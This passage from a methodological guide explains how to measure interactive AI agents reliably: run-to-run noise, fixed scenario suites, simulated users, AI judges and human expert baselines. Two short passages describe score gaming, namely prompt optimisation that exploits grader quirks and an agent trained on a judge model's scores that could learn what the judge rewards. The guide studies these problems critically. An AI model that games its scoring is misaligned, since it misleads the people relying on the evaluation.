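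Each worker talked to six bots in random order without knowing which was which. One was deliberately broken and gave random replies in which a program had replaced some of the words. The researchers discarded all ratings from any worker who didn't rate this bot significantly lower than the others. Then they repeated the whole evaluation with the same settings.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
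| Workers | 249 | 248 |
| Workers kept | 173 (69.5%) | 139 (56.0%) |
| Conversations | 1,525 | 1,480 |
| Conversations kept | 1,075 | 838 |

The bots' overall scores in the two runs correlated at 0.969. For individual criteria, the correlation ranged from 0.646 (how robotic the bot seemed) to 0.960 (how fluent it was). Each run cost at most $250, partly because the pay came to less than $1.50 an hour.

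The researchers also tested every pair of bots for a significant difference. The two runs led to the same conclusion for 84% of the 45 pairs at the 10% significance level and 82% at the 5% level, so they disagreed on seven or eight pairs. The same bot came first both times, but the order of the bottom three was reversed.

The correlation can be this high despite these disagreements because the bots differed so much in quality. On the rescaled ratings, the published scores imply a standard deviation of about 0.28 between bots and an error of about 0.05 in each run. With one run per bot, the smallest detectable difference is then 0.20, but neighbouring bots in the ranking were only 0.09 apart on average. The evaluation could therefore easily separate good bots from bad ones, but it often couldn't distinguish between good bots with neighbouring ranks. Among the six best bots in the first run,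 the correlation between runs falls to 0.82 because their scores were less than half as spread out, not because the measurement was worse.

A few extreme systems can inflate a correlation much more than this. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reports that one automatic measure of translation quality had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings across 22 English–German translation systems, but −0.01 without the two outliers. A team that wants to compare its best agents should therefore calculate the correlation among agents of similar quality, or report the error in points.

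Ji and colleagues' filter is sensible because it doesn't depend on how the real bots compare with each other. However, they don't appear to report how well the runs agreed without it, so its contribution is unclear. The share of workers who failed rose from 30% to 44% between two supposedly identical runs, which suggests that the two groups of workers differed. Both runs also used the same website, instructions and filter, so any bias from these would appear in both and leave the correlation high.

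### Precise scores can still mislead

An agent's training loss hardly changes when a team recalculates it on the same recordings, but DeepMind's team found that the version with the lowest loss wasn't the one people preferred. In a more extreme case, Ji and colleagues found a correlation of −0.88 between their human scores and BLEU, an automatic measure that counts the word sequences a reply shares with a reference reply, so choosing chatbots by BLEU would have favoured the ones people rated lowest.

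Large, repeatable gains can be misleading too. On several benchmarks, Zeng and colleagues found that automatic methods raised agents' scores by 10 to 40 points, far more than noise could explain. They then added a single sentence to the original agent's instructions, usually one that exploited a quirk of the scoring, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. That sentence alone reproduced a median of 90% of the gain. After they fixed the scoring, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

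A score with a small bias can still be more useful than an unbiased score with much more noise. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) compared automatic measures with human ratings of translations. One of them, BERTScore, identified the better of two systems about as often as 600 human ratings of each system would. Even if raters always gave each translation its correct score, a team would need at least 10,000 ratings to detect a difference of 1 point on a 100-point scale. The analysis treats the average human rating as the truth, so it can't reveal mistakes that most raters share.

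Noisy scores are adequate for detecting large differences. If two agents' true scores are 10 points apart and the run-to-run standard deviation is 2 points, a single run of each would rank them in the wrong order only about once in 5,000 comparisons. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the order would still be right 92% of the time.

More runs reduce only the random part of the error. If a score has a bias of $b$ and a team averages $R$ runs, the expected size of the total error is

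$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{R}}.$$

If a score has a bias of 3 points and a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, its root-mean-square error is 3.6 points for one run and 3.2 points for the average of four. Averaging more runs never brings the error below 3 points. When a team compares two agents, bias affects the difference between their scores only if it is larger for one agent than for the other.

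### A rule for deciding

Before relying on a live score to choose between agents, a team can work through these steps:

1. Choose the smallest difference that would change the decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends starting here, because a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. A team deciding whether to replace a working product might ignore anything below 5 points.

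2. Estimate the run-to-run standard deviation, and allow for the estimate being too low. The same guide cites advice to use at least 20 pilot runs, which in the Playhouse would take about 3,660 hours. A team that can't afford this can start from the variation between participants and check what happens if the true figure is half as large again.

3. Calculate the number of runs, and fix it before seeing any results. Stopping as soon as a difference looks significant produces more false alarms. For a 5-point difference, a standard deviation of 2 points requires three runs of each agent, and one of 3 points requires six.

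4. If that is too expensive, calculate the smallest detectable difference for the runs that the team can afford. Anything smaller counts as unresolved. The team can still pick the higher scorer if both agents cost the same to build and use, but it shouldn't claim an improvement.

5. Look for biases that could change the difference between the agents, such as setters adapting to them or judges recognizing one agent's successes more easily. If these could plausibly be as large as the difference from step 1, the team should fix them before it pays for more runs.

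6. If the winner came from a larger group of candidates, test it again with new people and new requests, alongside the agent it would replace, and base the decision on the new scores alone.

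## Reducing the error with fixed scenarios and repeated attempts

Detecting a 3-point difference between two agents through live evaluation can take one person more than a year. DeepMind's team wanted to test hundreds of agents, so it replaced the live setter with recorded requests, which were the same for every agent. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* calls this method the Standardised Test Suite.

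### How the Standardised Test Suite works

The team first searched a month of recordings in which one person set tasks for another, using only recordings that no agent had trained on. It defined 16 categories of request, such as lifting an object, arranging several objects or answering a yes/no question, and picked ten scenarios for each. The scenarios in each category range from easy to hard, though the researchers judged difficulty by intuition.

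To test an agent, a program restores the simulated house to its recorded state and replays the beginning of the episode. The agent sees and reads what the recorded solver saw and read, and the program forces it to repeat the solver's actions. At a set moment, such as just after the instruction, the agent takes over and acts freely for a fixed time. In one scenario, the setter has asked the solver to pick up a pillow and use it to touch the candle to the right of a yellow candle. One agent did this correctly, but another picked up the yellow candle and touched a cushion with it.

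The program records ten such continuations for each scenario, or 1,600 per agent. People then skip through each video and place one marker at the first moment of success or failure. An agent's score is the share of its continuations that they mark as successes, and the team ranks its agents by it.

Scores by category can reveal problems that the total score hides. An agent that couldn't see did reasonably well at answering questions, presumably by guessing common answers, but failed almost completely at following instructions. The total score doesn't penalize guessing.

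Fixing the requests also removes two biases of live evaluation, because setters can't make things easier for a weak agent or drift in their habits between agents' tests. Agents also don't have to keep up with a person in real time, so the team could test the agent that was too large for live evaluation.

### How well the suite predicted live scores

The suite's ranking of agents had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the ranking from live evaluation, compared with 0.64 for scripted tasks and 0.46 for log probabilities. The published p-values imply that these comparisons covered only about 19 agents. With so few agents, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 0.56 to 0.92 for the suite and 0.26 to 0.85 for scripted tasks. The suite is probably the best of the three measures, but some of its lead over scripted tasks could be due to chance.

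The study also included deliberately weakened agents, such as the agent without vision and one trained on a sixteenth of the data. Including them raises the correlation, while noise in the live scores lowers it, so the suite could track true success rates better or worse than the correlation of 0.81 suggests.

The team points out that researchers could raise the correlation further by choosing or filtering scenarios. Anyone who does this should check the result on new agents, because with 160 scenarios and 19 agents, some subset will match the live ranking closely by chance.

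The savings in human time are clearer. The suite took less than a sixth of the human hours of a live evaluation. For the suite, that would be at most about 30 hours per agent, or little more than a minute per continuation. The team evaluated 5.5 times as many agents per month with 25% fewer annotators.

### What ten attempts buy

Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of its continuations on a suite of 160 scenarios. The variance of a single verdict is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. In this invented example, 0.12 of it comes from differences between scenarios and 0.09 from differences between attempts at the same scenario. The earlier formula for tasks and attempts then gives these standard errors:

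| Design | Continuations to rate | Standard error for similar scenarios | Standard error for these scenarios only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 scenarios, 1 attempt each | 160 | 3.6 points | 2.4 points |
| 160 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 1,600 | 2.8 points | 0.75 points |
| 160 scenarios, 100 attempts each | 16,000 | 2.7 points | 0.24 points |
| 320 scenarios, 5 attempts each | 1,600 | 2.1 points | 0.75 points |
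| 1,600 scenarios, 1 attempt each | 1,600 | 1.15 points | 0.75 points |

Running each scenario ten times instead of once requires ten times as much rating. The extra work is worthwhile for a team that only cares about these 160 scenarios, because it cuts the standard error from 2.4 to 0.75 points. If a team wants to predict success in other scenarios of the same kind, the standard error falls only from 3.6 to 2.8 points, and no number of attempts would bring it below 2.7.

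Treating all 1,600 continuations as independent gives a standard error of √(0.21/1,600), or 1.15 points. As the last row shows, this would be the right standard error for generalizing to similar scenarios only if the suite had 1,600 different scenarios.

For the same number of ratings, then, more scenarios are never worse than more attempts. But somebody has to find and check each scenario. If a scenario costs $c_s$ and an attempt costs $c_a$, the number of attempts per scenario that gives the smallest standard error for a fixed budget is

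$$N = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\times\frac{c_s}{c_a}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance between attempts (0.09) and $\tau^2$ the variance between scenarios (0.12). If a scenario takes 30 minutes to prepare and a continuation takes one minute to rate, $N$ is 4.7, so about five attempts would be best for a single evaluation.

Reusing the suite lowers the best number of attempts per scenario. If a team tests 100 agents on the same suite, the 30 minutes of preparation come to 0.3 minutes per agent, and the formula gives 0.5 attempts per scenario, which in practice means one. DeepMind's team tested more than 500 agents, so under these assumed times it would have learned more about their general ability from a larger suite with fewer attempts per scenario. A second attempt at each scenario is still useful, because a team can't estimate the two variances separately without repeats.

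### Comparing agents on the same scenarios

A scenario with a badly hidden object is hard for every agent. If two agents both face it, it lowers both scores, and most of the effect cancels when the team subtracts one score from the other. For agents A and B with $N$ attempts at each of $M$ shared scenarios, the variance of the difference is

$$\frac{\tau_A^2+\tau_B^2-2r\,\tau_A\tau_B+(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/N}{M},$$

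where $r$ is the correlation between the agents' success probabilities across scenarios. If both agents have the variances from the example and $r$ is 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 2.0 points. If each agent had its own 160 scenarios, $r$ would be 0 and the standard error 4.0 points. Sharing scenarios therefore cuts the smallest detectable difference from about 11 points to 6 without any extra rating.

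A team can use this without estimating $r$ by subtracting one agent's success rate from the other's in each scenario, taking the standard deviation of the 160 differences, and dividing it by √160.

Milletarì and Kundu used sets of about 100 business tasks to compare a language model before and after further training. On the 104 booking tasks, its success rate rose from 53.4% to 62.7%. The two rates have standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points, but they report a standard error of only 1.1 points for the 9.3-point gain. With 20 attempts per task, randomness between attempts alone would produce about that much error, so the 1.1 seems to apply only to these 104 tasks. The gain probably extends to similar tasks too, because 62 tasks improved and 24 got worse. Chance would produce such an uneven split less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

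Shared scenarios make it harder to check a winning agent's lead. The top scorer among 500 agents may have been lucky in its attempts, and it may also happen to suit these particular scenarios. A second run of the suite would show whether luck in the attempts raised its score, but not whether the choice of scenarios did. To measure how much of the lead is general, the team needs new scenarios or live setters.

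### When to add people or judges

Extra scenarios help less if they come from the same few people. If 20 setters supplied all 160 scenarios, the team should probably record new setters before collecting more requests from those 20.

More judges are worth paying for when only a few people rate the recordings, especially if the team wants an accurate score for a single agent. To compare two agents, it's often enough for each judge to rate the same number of recordings from each agent, in random order.

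More attempts are the best use of a team's budget when it wants to know whether a software update has changed an agent's behaviour on a known set of scenarios. They also show how consistently the agent succeeds at each scenario, which matters if a single failure would have serious consequences.

### What a fixed suite can't test

After the agent takes over, the setter does nothing, because the recorded setter was responding to the recorded solver and the rest of the recording would rarely fit what the agent does. The suite therefore can't test whether an agent asks a useful question and acts on the answer, or hands an object to another person. A team can cut a recorded conversation into several scenarios and judge the agent's next reply in each, but every scenario then continues the human solver's conversation, so the agent never has to recover from its own mistakes. DeepMind's team suggested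 using trained agents as setters instead.

The method also needs a world that a program can restore exactly. Restoring it exactly took DeepMind's team considerable engineering even in a simulation, and would be practically impossible in a real kitchen. For phone apps, researchers can build copies that always start in the same state. In *APPSim-Bench* (2026), seven annotators compared screenshots of real apps with screenshots of such copies. They couldn't decide which was real in 46.3% of 510 judgments, but when they did decide, they were right 81% of the time. The copies also leave out pages that the tasks don't need, which the researchers estimate accounts for at most 4.28% of the measured success.

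Scenarios also become too easy. DeepMind's best agents soon reached the average human annotator's score on the first suite. If difficulty is uneven, scores can stall even earlier. They might climb from 40% to 60% as agents master the easy and medium scenarios, then stop rising because the rest are much harder.

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduced a new suite of 162 scenarios, taken from episodes in which people had tried to challenge an agent. The new suite leaves more room for improvement, but it may put older agents at a disadvantage if people were aiming at those agents' particular weaknesses. Scores on the new suite aren't comparable with scores on the old one. The researchers' solution is to label each scenario with its version and keep testing new agents on the old versions too.

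### Replaying a conversation with a simulated user

Language models can now play the setter after the takeover. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) applies this idea to recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. A programmer's recorded complaint that the agent saved a change too early makes no sense if the new agent waits, so the system extracts what the programmer wanted, what would satisfy them, and what prompted each request. After every turn by the new agent, a language model checks which of these conditions now apply and writes the user's next message.

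To test the simulated users, the researchers replayed 89 sessions with two versions of a coding agent. They instructed one version to repeat the actions that had annoyed the real programmer and the other to avoid them. If the simulated user is good, the version that avoids those actions should score higher on a measure that combines finished work with how many messages the user had to send. With the new system, that version scored higher on 52 tasks and lower on 23. With an earlier system that could only send the programmer's original messages, its advantage was small enough to be due to chance. When the agent did something different from the recorded session, the earlier system usually had no suitable message and just told the agent to continue.

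The new simulated users still behave differently from the people they imitate. In 52% of replays, they asked for work that the programmer had never requested. When 16 programmers read replays of their own sessions, they marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them.

### Do simulated users rank agents as people do?

The most favourable evidence for simulating users comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025). It collected 909 conversations in which people used one of nine language models for mathematics tutoring or for writing a document. Simulated users then did the same tasks, and a language model rated the results. Giving the simulated users a detailed profile of each person's knowledge and writing style raised the rank correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring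 and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. Simulation cost less than 3% as much as the human study.

These correlations cover 27 groups, each combining a model with a difficulty level or type of document. If human and simulated users both give lower ratings on hard problems, that alone will produce some correlation, even if the simulated users can't tell the models apart. The profiles also came from the conversations that the simulated users were imitating, so a team would need human conversations before it could use this method.

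Kim and colleagues compared their ranking of five language models with one based on real users' coding sessions. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.80, compared with 0.60 for the earlier system's published ranking. Five models make only ten pairs, so the new system had one pair in the wrong order and the earlier one had two, a difference too small to be convincing.

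A larger comparison by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested six simulated users on 351 real sessions with nine agents. The best, from SimulatorArena, reached a tau of 0.67, which means it put six of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order. Another, based on Sonnet 5, got ten pairs wrong, although it resembled real users more closely on the study's other measures. A simulated user can hide a difference between agents. In one case, the user had asked for a logo and a banner. One agent delivered both images and another delivered only instructions for making them with a different program, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

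### Do they give the right success rate?

An evaluation with simulated users can rank agents correctly and still overstate how well all of them perform. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people who played customers on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-Bench. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, succeeding 77.8% of the time with the most favourable one.

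The simulated customers probably made the work easier. They tended to give all their details at once, whereas people revealed them gradually. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% for people. When the researchers told one model to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its habits improved, but it resembled people less overall and matched their success rates less closely.

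An accurate average can also hide large errors. Seshadri and colleagues chose their 18 tasks so that the agent's average success rate with a simulated customer was 50%. With people in the United States it was 45.2%, only 4.8 points lower, because errors on the hardest tasks partly cancelled out errors in the opposite direction on the moderately difficult ones. The gap within each difficulty level averaged 15.1 points, though some of that is chance.

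How closely simulated results match results with real people also depends on who those people are. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results differed from the real ones by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A team that relies on one simulated customer could miss that its agent serves some people much worse than others.

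Making simulated users sound more human won't necessarily fix this. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) found that methods that scored well on human-like conversation didn't always reproduce the successes and failures that occurred with real people, so a team has to check both the conversation and the outcomes.

### AI judges

Language models can also rate the recordings in place of people, and they often agree closely with people when given written criteria for success. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge model agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of the criteria for 100 phone-agent recordings, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. But only one person rated each recording, so these figures don't measure how often two people would have agreed.

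*EVIDENT* (2026) had three judge models sort 126 recordings of agents using computers into four outcomes. The models chose the same outcome as people 88 to 92% of the time. They rarely disagreed about whether the agent had completed the task, but disagreed more often about whether it had found proper evidence for its answer.

In *iOSWorld* (2026), the judge model disagreed with people on 148 individual criteria. It was too lenient on 79 and too strict on 69, so the errors nearly cancel, though they might not for a much better agent.

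Ratings of a whole conversation are less trustworthy. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave the agent much higher ratings than the customers who had talked to it did for human-likeness and willingness to use it again, but slightly lower ratings for completing the task. τ-Bench's scoring program disagreed with the customers even more. Of the conversations it failed, the customers rated 70.6% as successful, and of those it passed, they rated 33% as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither is clearly right, since later audits found faults in the benchmark's scoring and the customers may have overlooked some of the agent's mistakes.

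A judge that only reads recordings also can't assess a situation that never arose. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied characters in a simulated family, using 32 criteria such as how a character handles conflict. Two AI judges that read recordings matched human verdicts 33% and 40% of the time. A third judge, which joined the family as a character and provoked the situations it needed to see, matched them 70% of the time. Much of the difference came from missing evidence, because the judges that read recordings gave no verdict in nearly half of the cases. The third judge still caught only 87 of the 144 failures that people had identified.

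### How large a human check must be

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing many agents with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. This is sensible, but a small check can detect only large errors. With success rates with people of around 60% and 50 independent conversations per agent, the smallest detectable difference between two agents is about 27 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 380 conversations per agent, or somewhat fewer if both agents attempt the same tasks. A team with a limited budget should therefore save its human conversations for the two or three agents it is seriously considering.

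## Measuring expert human performance

DeepMind's papers report that people acting as solvers in the Playhouse succeeded about 96% of the time with live setters. On the replayed scenarios of the Standardised Test Suite, the average annotator scored about 73%, while experts scored close to 100%. An agent that scored 80% on the suite would beat the average annotator but fall far short of the experts, so calling it "human-level" would mean little unless the team said which humans.

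A human reference is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the agents, under stated conditions. The reference is an expert ceiling if the people are skilled and the team treats their score as full competence, though agents can score higher.

Many published human baselines omit the conditions under which people were tested. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 tests of AI models that work with images and text. Of the 49 that included a human baseline, only one reported a time limit for participants and only one reported their screen resolution.

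*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, but its rules on human baselines suit other tests equally well. At a minimum, a report must give the number of participants, their qualifications, their scores, the time they had and the resources they could use. For full credit, it must also explain how the evaluators found and motivated the participants, how long a typical question took, how uncertain the scores are, and how the human test differed from the AI's. Developers don't yet follow the whole standard consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports with it and found that a few of the recommended details were missing from all three.

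### Who counts as an expert

A team should define expertise before the test, using something other than the test score. Hours of experience, a professional qualification or a separate qualifying test could each serve as the criterion. Suppose 40 people each attempt 25 tasks and all have a true success rate of 75%. By luck alone, the top ten will average about 86%. If the team called those ten its experts, it would report an expert success rate of about 86% when their true rate is 75%.

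The Playhouse figure for experts may have this problem. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports in a caption that experts can achieve close to 100% ("data not shown"), but it doesn't report how the team chose the experts, how many there were or how many scenarios they attempted.

Recruitment also affects measured expert performance. McCaslin and colleagues want evaluators to disclose anything that could bias the sample, such as experts who all come from one research group. In DeepMind's SIMA studies, the agent had learned largely by imitating recorded human play, and the experienced players came from the group that had recorded it. They were a convenient choice because they already knew the games and the recording software, but players from elsewhere might be better or worse.

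People who know a subject well can still be clumsy with the controls. Practice improved people's scores in the Playhouse, so a team that wants an expert ceiling should let its experts practise on tasks outside the test until their scores stop rising. If the team wants to know how people cope with something new, it should test them without practice. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study in which 458 members of the public played small abstract games without instructions and had to work out the rules. Each person had only one attempt at a game, because the study was meant to measure learning.

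Participants also need a reason to try, because a poorly motivated group gives a low reference score, which makes the AI look better than it is. In the Playhouse, some people didn't attempt the task. ARC Prize paid participants about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved.

### Giving people and agents the same test

People and agents should have the same information, tools and time. ARC Prize gave its players the same opening text as the AI systems and told neither group that it was taking an ARC Prize test. SIMA agents see the game's screen and control it with a keyboard and mouse, as human players do.

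The same interface can be harder for human players than for agents. Both faced network delays, but the 2024 SIMA agent had learned to compensate because its training shifted the recorded actions in time relative to the images. Players need practice to get used to a delay.

Some differences are hard to avoid, and a team should at least report them. In *SIMA 2*, some tasks consist of several instructions in a row. The agent received each instruction after completing the previous one, while players got the whole list at the start and had to follow it in order. The list let players plan ahead, but they could also lose their place in it.

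People should know the scoring rules too. Players who don't know that SIMA's judges penalize irrelevant actions have no reason to avoid a harmless look at a menu. In the Playhouse, some judges failed solvers for typing an unnecessary chat message, which a friendly person might do without thinking.

People who set tasks live adapt their requests to the solver, so a skilled person may face a harder test than the agent unless the team fixes the requests in advance.

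The team should then put recordings of people and agents into one queue, in random order, and have the same judges rate them all without knowing which are which. The queue should include reference episodes from both groups.

Repeating the human test is awkward because people remember the tasks. One solution is to divide 160 scenarios into four sets of 40 and give each expert one set. With 20 experts, each scenario gets five attempts, and nobody sees a scenario twice. For a second run, the team can recruit new experts or have the same people take a different set. The team should run the human and agent tests during the same weeks, so that any change in the judges' habits affects both.

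### Where the Playhouse annotators lost 27 points

The average annotator scored 73%, 27 points short of a perfect score. DeepMind reviewed 100 failed attempts and attributed 59 to the players and 41 to the judges. If these failures were typical, the 27 points divide roughly as follows.

| Reason for the failure | Failures out of 100 | Share of the missing 27 points |
|---|---|---|
| The player made no attempt | 25 | 6.8 |
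| The player was imprecise or inattentive | 19 | 5.1 |
| The player ran out of time | 13 | 3.5 |
| The player couldn't control the avatar | 2 | 0.5 |
| The judge marked a success as a failure by mistake | 11 | 3.0 |
| The judge was too strict | 15 | 4.1 |
| The player's answer was ambiguous | 15 | 4.1 |

The last three rows are the judging problems, which account for about 11 points. If all of those cases were really successes, the annotators' true success rate would be about 84%.

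That estimate is rough. With a sample of 100, the judges' true share of the failures could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 51%, or 8 to 14 points. An ambiguous answer could also be the player's fault, and a strict verdict may be a defensible reading of the instructions. Only the plain mistakes, which account for 3 points, are clearly the judges' fault.

More importantly, the team reviewed no attempts that judges had marked as successes. Some of those were presumably failures, which would lower the true success rate. If the judges' balanced accuracy on these recordings was 90%, as it was on the reference episodes, they wrongly passed about one attempt in a hundred, and the true rate would be about 83%. If they wrongly passed one in ten of the attempts they marked as successes, the true rate would be about 77%. Reviewing 100 judged successes would have removed most of this uncertainty.

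Leaving out the 25 failures in which annotators attempted nothing would raise their raw score from 73% to 78%. This seems fair if the aim is to measure skill, because a person who does nothing is probably distracted or has a technical problem. Leaving out an agent's empty attempts would be less fair, since an agent that freezes has failed its user. A team could report the human score both with and without empty attempts, provided it decides what counts as one before seeing the results.

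Judging errors also limit how high an expert can score. An expert who succeeded unambiguously every time would still lose 3 or 4 points if judges made plain mistakes at the same rate. If judges were also as strict with the expert as with everyone else, and found as many answers ambiguous, the score would be about 87%. The reported score of nearly 100% is therefore plausible only if the experts' attempts were unusually clear, or the team corrected the verdicts or used more lenient judges.

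### Experienced players and newcomers in video games

To evaluate the first SIMA agent, Abi Raad and colleagues had experienced players attempt a separate set of tasks in *No Man's Sky*, a game about exploring planets. The tasks ranged from "walk forward" to using a scanner to identify new animals. The same judges rated the players' and agents' attempts without knowing who had made them.

The players succeeded 60% of the time and the agent 34%. A version of the agent that never saw the instructions succeeded 11% of the time, which roughly indicates how often plausible behaviour succeeds by accident. The description of the comparison doesn't give the number of players or attempts. But even with 50 independent attempts on each side, the 26-point difference would be 2.7 times its standard error, so the players were very probably better.

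The 60% score is a much less certain guide to how well people can play. Some players failed because they opened the starship menu before recharging a mining tool, or switched on a scanner before mining oxygen, though they may have been able to do what the instruction asked. The score measures how often experienced players did the task directly, under a strict rule, so calling it the limit of human ability would be misleading.

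For SIMA 2, DeepMind's team collected human scores on its whole set of tasks, again from experienced players of the games the agent had trained on. The paper presents the scores with and without the agent's time limits only in charts. On average, SIMA 2 came close to the players' time-limited score, and the team treats their score without limits as an approximate upper bound. The difference between the two human scores was large for combat tasks such as hunting a deer, which takes a patient approach and often a chase.

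The time-limited score is the fair comparison if speed is part of the task, and the score without a time limit is the better estimate of what these players can do. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported launch figures of 65% for SIMA 2, 31% for its predecessor and 71% for the average human. To interpret the 6-point gap between SIMA 2 and the average human, a reader has to know whether the 71% was measured with a time limit.

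The team also tested SIMA 2 in Minecraft and ASKA, a game about building a Viking village. SIMA 2 hadn't trained on either game. For comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played these two, and gave them written instructions on the rules and controls. Because people learned the basics within two or three tasks, the team used only their first attempts. Their success rate was about 19% across 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% across 25 ASKA tasks.

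Those percentages match 3 successes out of 16 and 8 out of 25, so there may have been only one attempt per task. If so, the 95% intervals run from 4% to 46% and from 15% to 54%. The agent also had at least one advantage over the newcomers in Minecraft, because SIMA 2 is built on Google's Gemini model, whose general training data included information about the game. This is less of a problem for ASKA, which only became available to players in 2024.

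A third group had played ASKA for several hours or more. The team compared their play with that of a SIMA 2 agent that had been practising the same tasks, and the agent's average score eventually overtook theirs. However, a Gemini model scored the play from 0 to 100, and the agent had trained on that model's scores. The rubric also deducted points for unnecessary actions. Over many rounds of training, the agent could learn which behaviour earned high scores, an opportunity the players did not have. A fairer test would use human judges, or at least a judge that was not used in the training.

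### Average expert, best expert or best attempt

A team with scores from several experts has to decide which number to publish, and that choice can matter more than the experts' skill. Suppose 24 experts all have a true success rate of 80% on every task, and each attempts the same 100 tasks.

| Summary | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Average expert, one attempt at each task | 80% |
| Best expert, one attempt at each task | 88% |
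| Average expert, best of three attempts at each task | 99% |
| Tasks that at least two of the experts solve | 100% |

The second row is higher than the first only because of luck. If $n$ equally skilled experts have scores with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected highest score is

$$\mu + \sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

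where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a value below $x$. The integral is 1.16 for 5 experts, 1.54 for 10 and 1.95 for 24. The best of 24 is therefore expected to score about two standard deviations above the mean by chance alone. With 100 tasks at an 80% success rate, the standard deviation is 4 points, which puts the best score at about 88%.

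Real experts differ in skill, so part of the top scorer's lead is genuine. If their true success rates also had a standard deviation of 4 points, the top scorer would, on average, score about 91% and have a true rate of about 85.5%. To find an expert ceiling, a team can retest the top few experts on new tasks and report only the new scores.

Reporting an expert's best attempt is fair only if the agent gets the same number of attempts and someone can tell which attempt was best. A programmer can run three versions of a program and keep the one that passes the tests, but a person who asks for a vase and gets it on the third try, after the first two were smashed, won't feel that the solver succeeded. McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting an AI model's maximum score as well as its mean for dangerous capabilities, because a single answer can be enough to cause harm. They also ask evaluators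 to report human results in the same form as the model's wherever possible.

Different summaries of human performance in ARC Prize's study give very different figures. ARC Prize describes its games as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people solved each one. In the 25 games with published results, people solved the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The average is 45% if each game counts equally. Both percentages slightly overstate human performance because ARC Prize dropped or revised games that proved too difficult.

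Whether a game counts as solvable also depends on how many people try it. If 10% of the public can solve a game, there is a 26% chance that at least two out of 10 people will solve it, and a 98% chance that at least two out of 54 will. Most of the 25 games had between 10 and 15 attempts, but one had 54.

ARC Prize also ranks players by how few actions they need, and it originally compared everyone with the second-best person on each level. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice ruled out the shortest route, so even perfect play afterwards couldn't match that person's action count. ARC Prize has since switched to the median player. The median is sensible when a few lucky or careless people could distort the result, but it describes an ordinary member of the public, so it can't serve as an expert ceiling.

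For most purposes, the main figure should be the average expert score with one attempt per task. A team can also report the spread between experts, so readers can see whether "expert level" is a narrow band or a range as wide as 60% to 95%.

### How many experts are enough

More attempts by the same few experts can't make up for a shortage of experts. Suppose that experts' true success rates average 80% with a standard deviation of 8 points, that all tasks are equally hard, and that a team can run about 500 attempts in total.

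| Experts | Attempts by each | Standard error | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 167 | 4.9 points | ± 21 points |
| 5 | 100 | 4.0 points | ± 11 points |
| 10 | 50 | 3.1 points | ± 7 points |
| 25 | 20 | 2.4 points | ± 5 points |

The interval for three experts is so wide because the multiplier for a sample of three is 4.30 instead of 1.96. A team that treated the 500 attempts as independent would report ± 3.5 points in every row.

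McCaslin and colleagues recommend choosing the sample size with a power calculation where possible. In an invented example of good reporting, they describe 15 experts with an average score of 62% and a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. Such a study would be respectable by current standards but still too imprecise to distinguish an expert average of 55% from one of 70%.

Comparing people and agents task by task cancels much of the variation in difficulty, but not the differences between experts.

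### A small reference or none

In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, experts are paid $200 an hour for up to eight hours, so 15 experts could cost $24,000 before bonuses. Three could cost $4,800 but would give a far less precise result. A team with little money might reasonably ask whether a reference based on so few experts is worth having.

One argument against it is that readers remember the number and forget the interval. If three experts average 78% and an agent scores 80%, someone will claim that the agent has beaten the experts. The comparison can also mislead when both scores are precise, because people and agents with equal success rates can have quite different abilities. DeepMind's team warns against reading too much into the comparison between SIMA 2 and newcomers, because people more often ran out of time while the agent more often explored badly.

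McCaslin and colleagues accept the absence of a human reference if recruiting people would be too costly, illegal or dangerous, or if the reference would add nothing because the tasks are trivially easy for people or weaker models have already far surpassed experts. In these cases, they want the report to explain the omission and give another point of comparison. One option is to ask a panel of experts in advance which scores would worry them. Comparing a new model only with other models is riskier, because each model can look unremarkable beside the last even as models become more dangerous.

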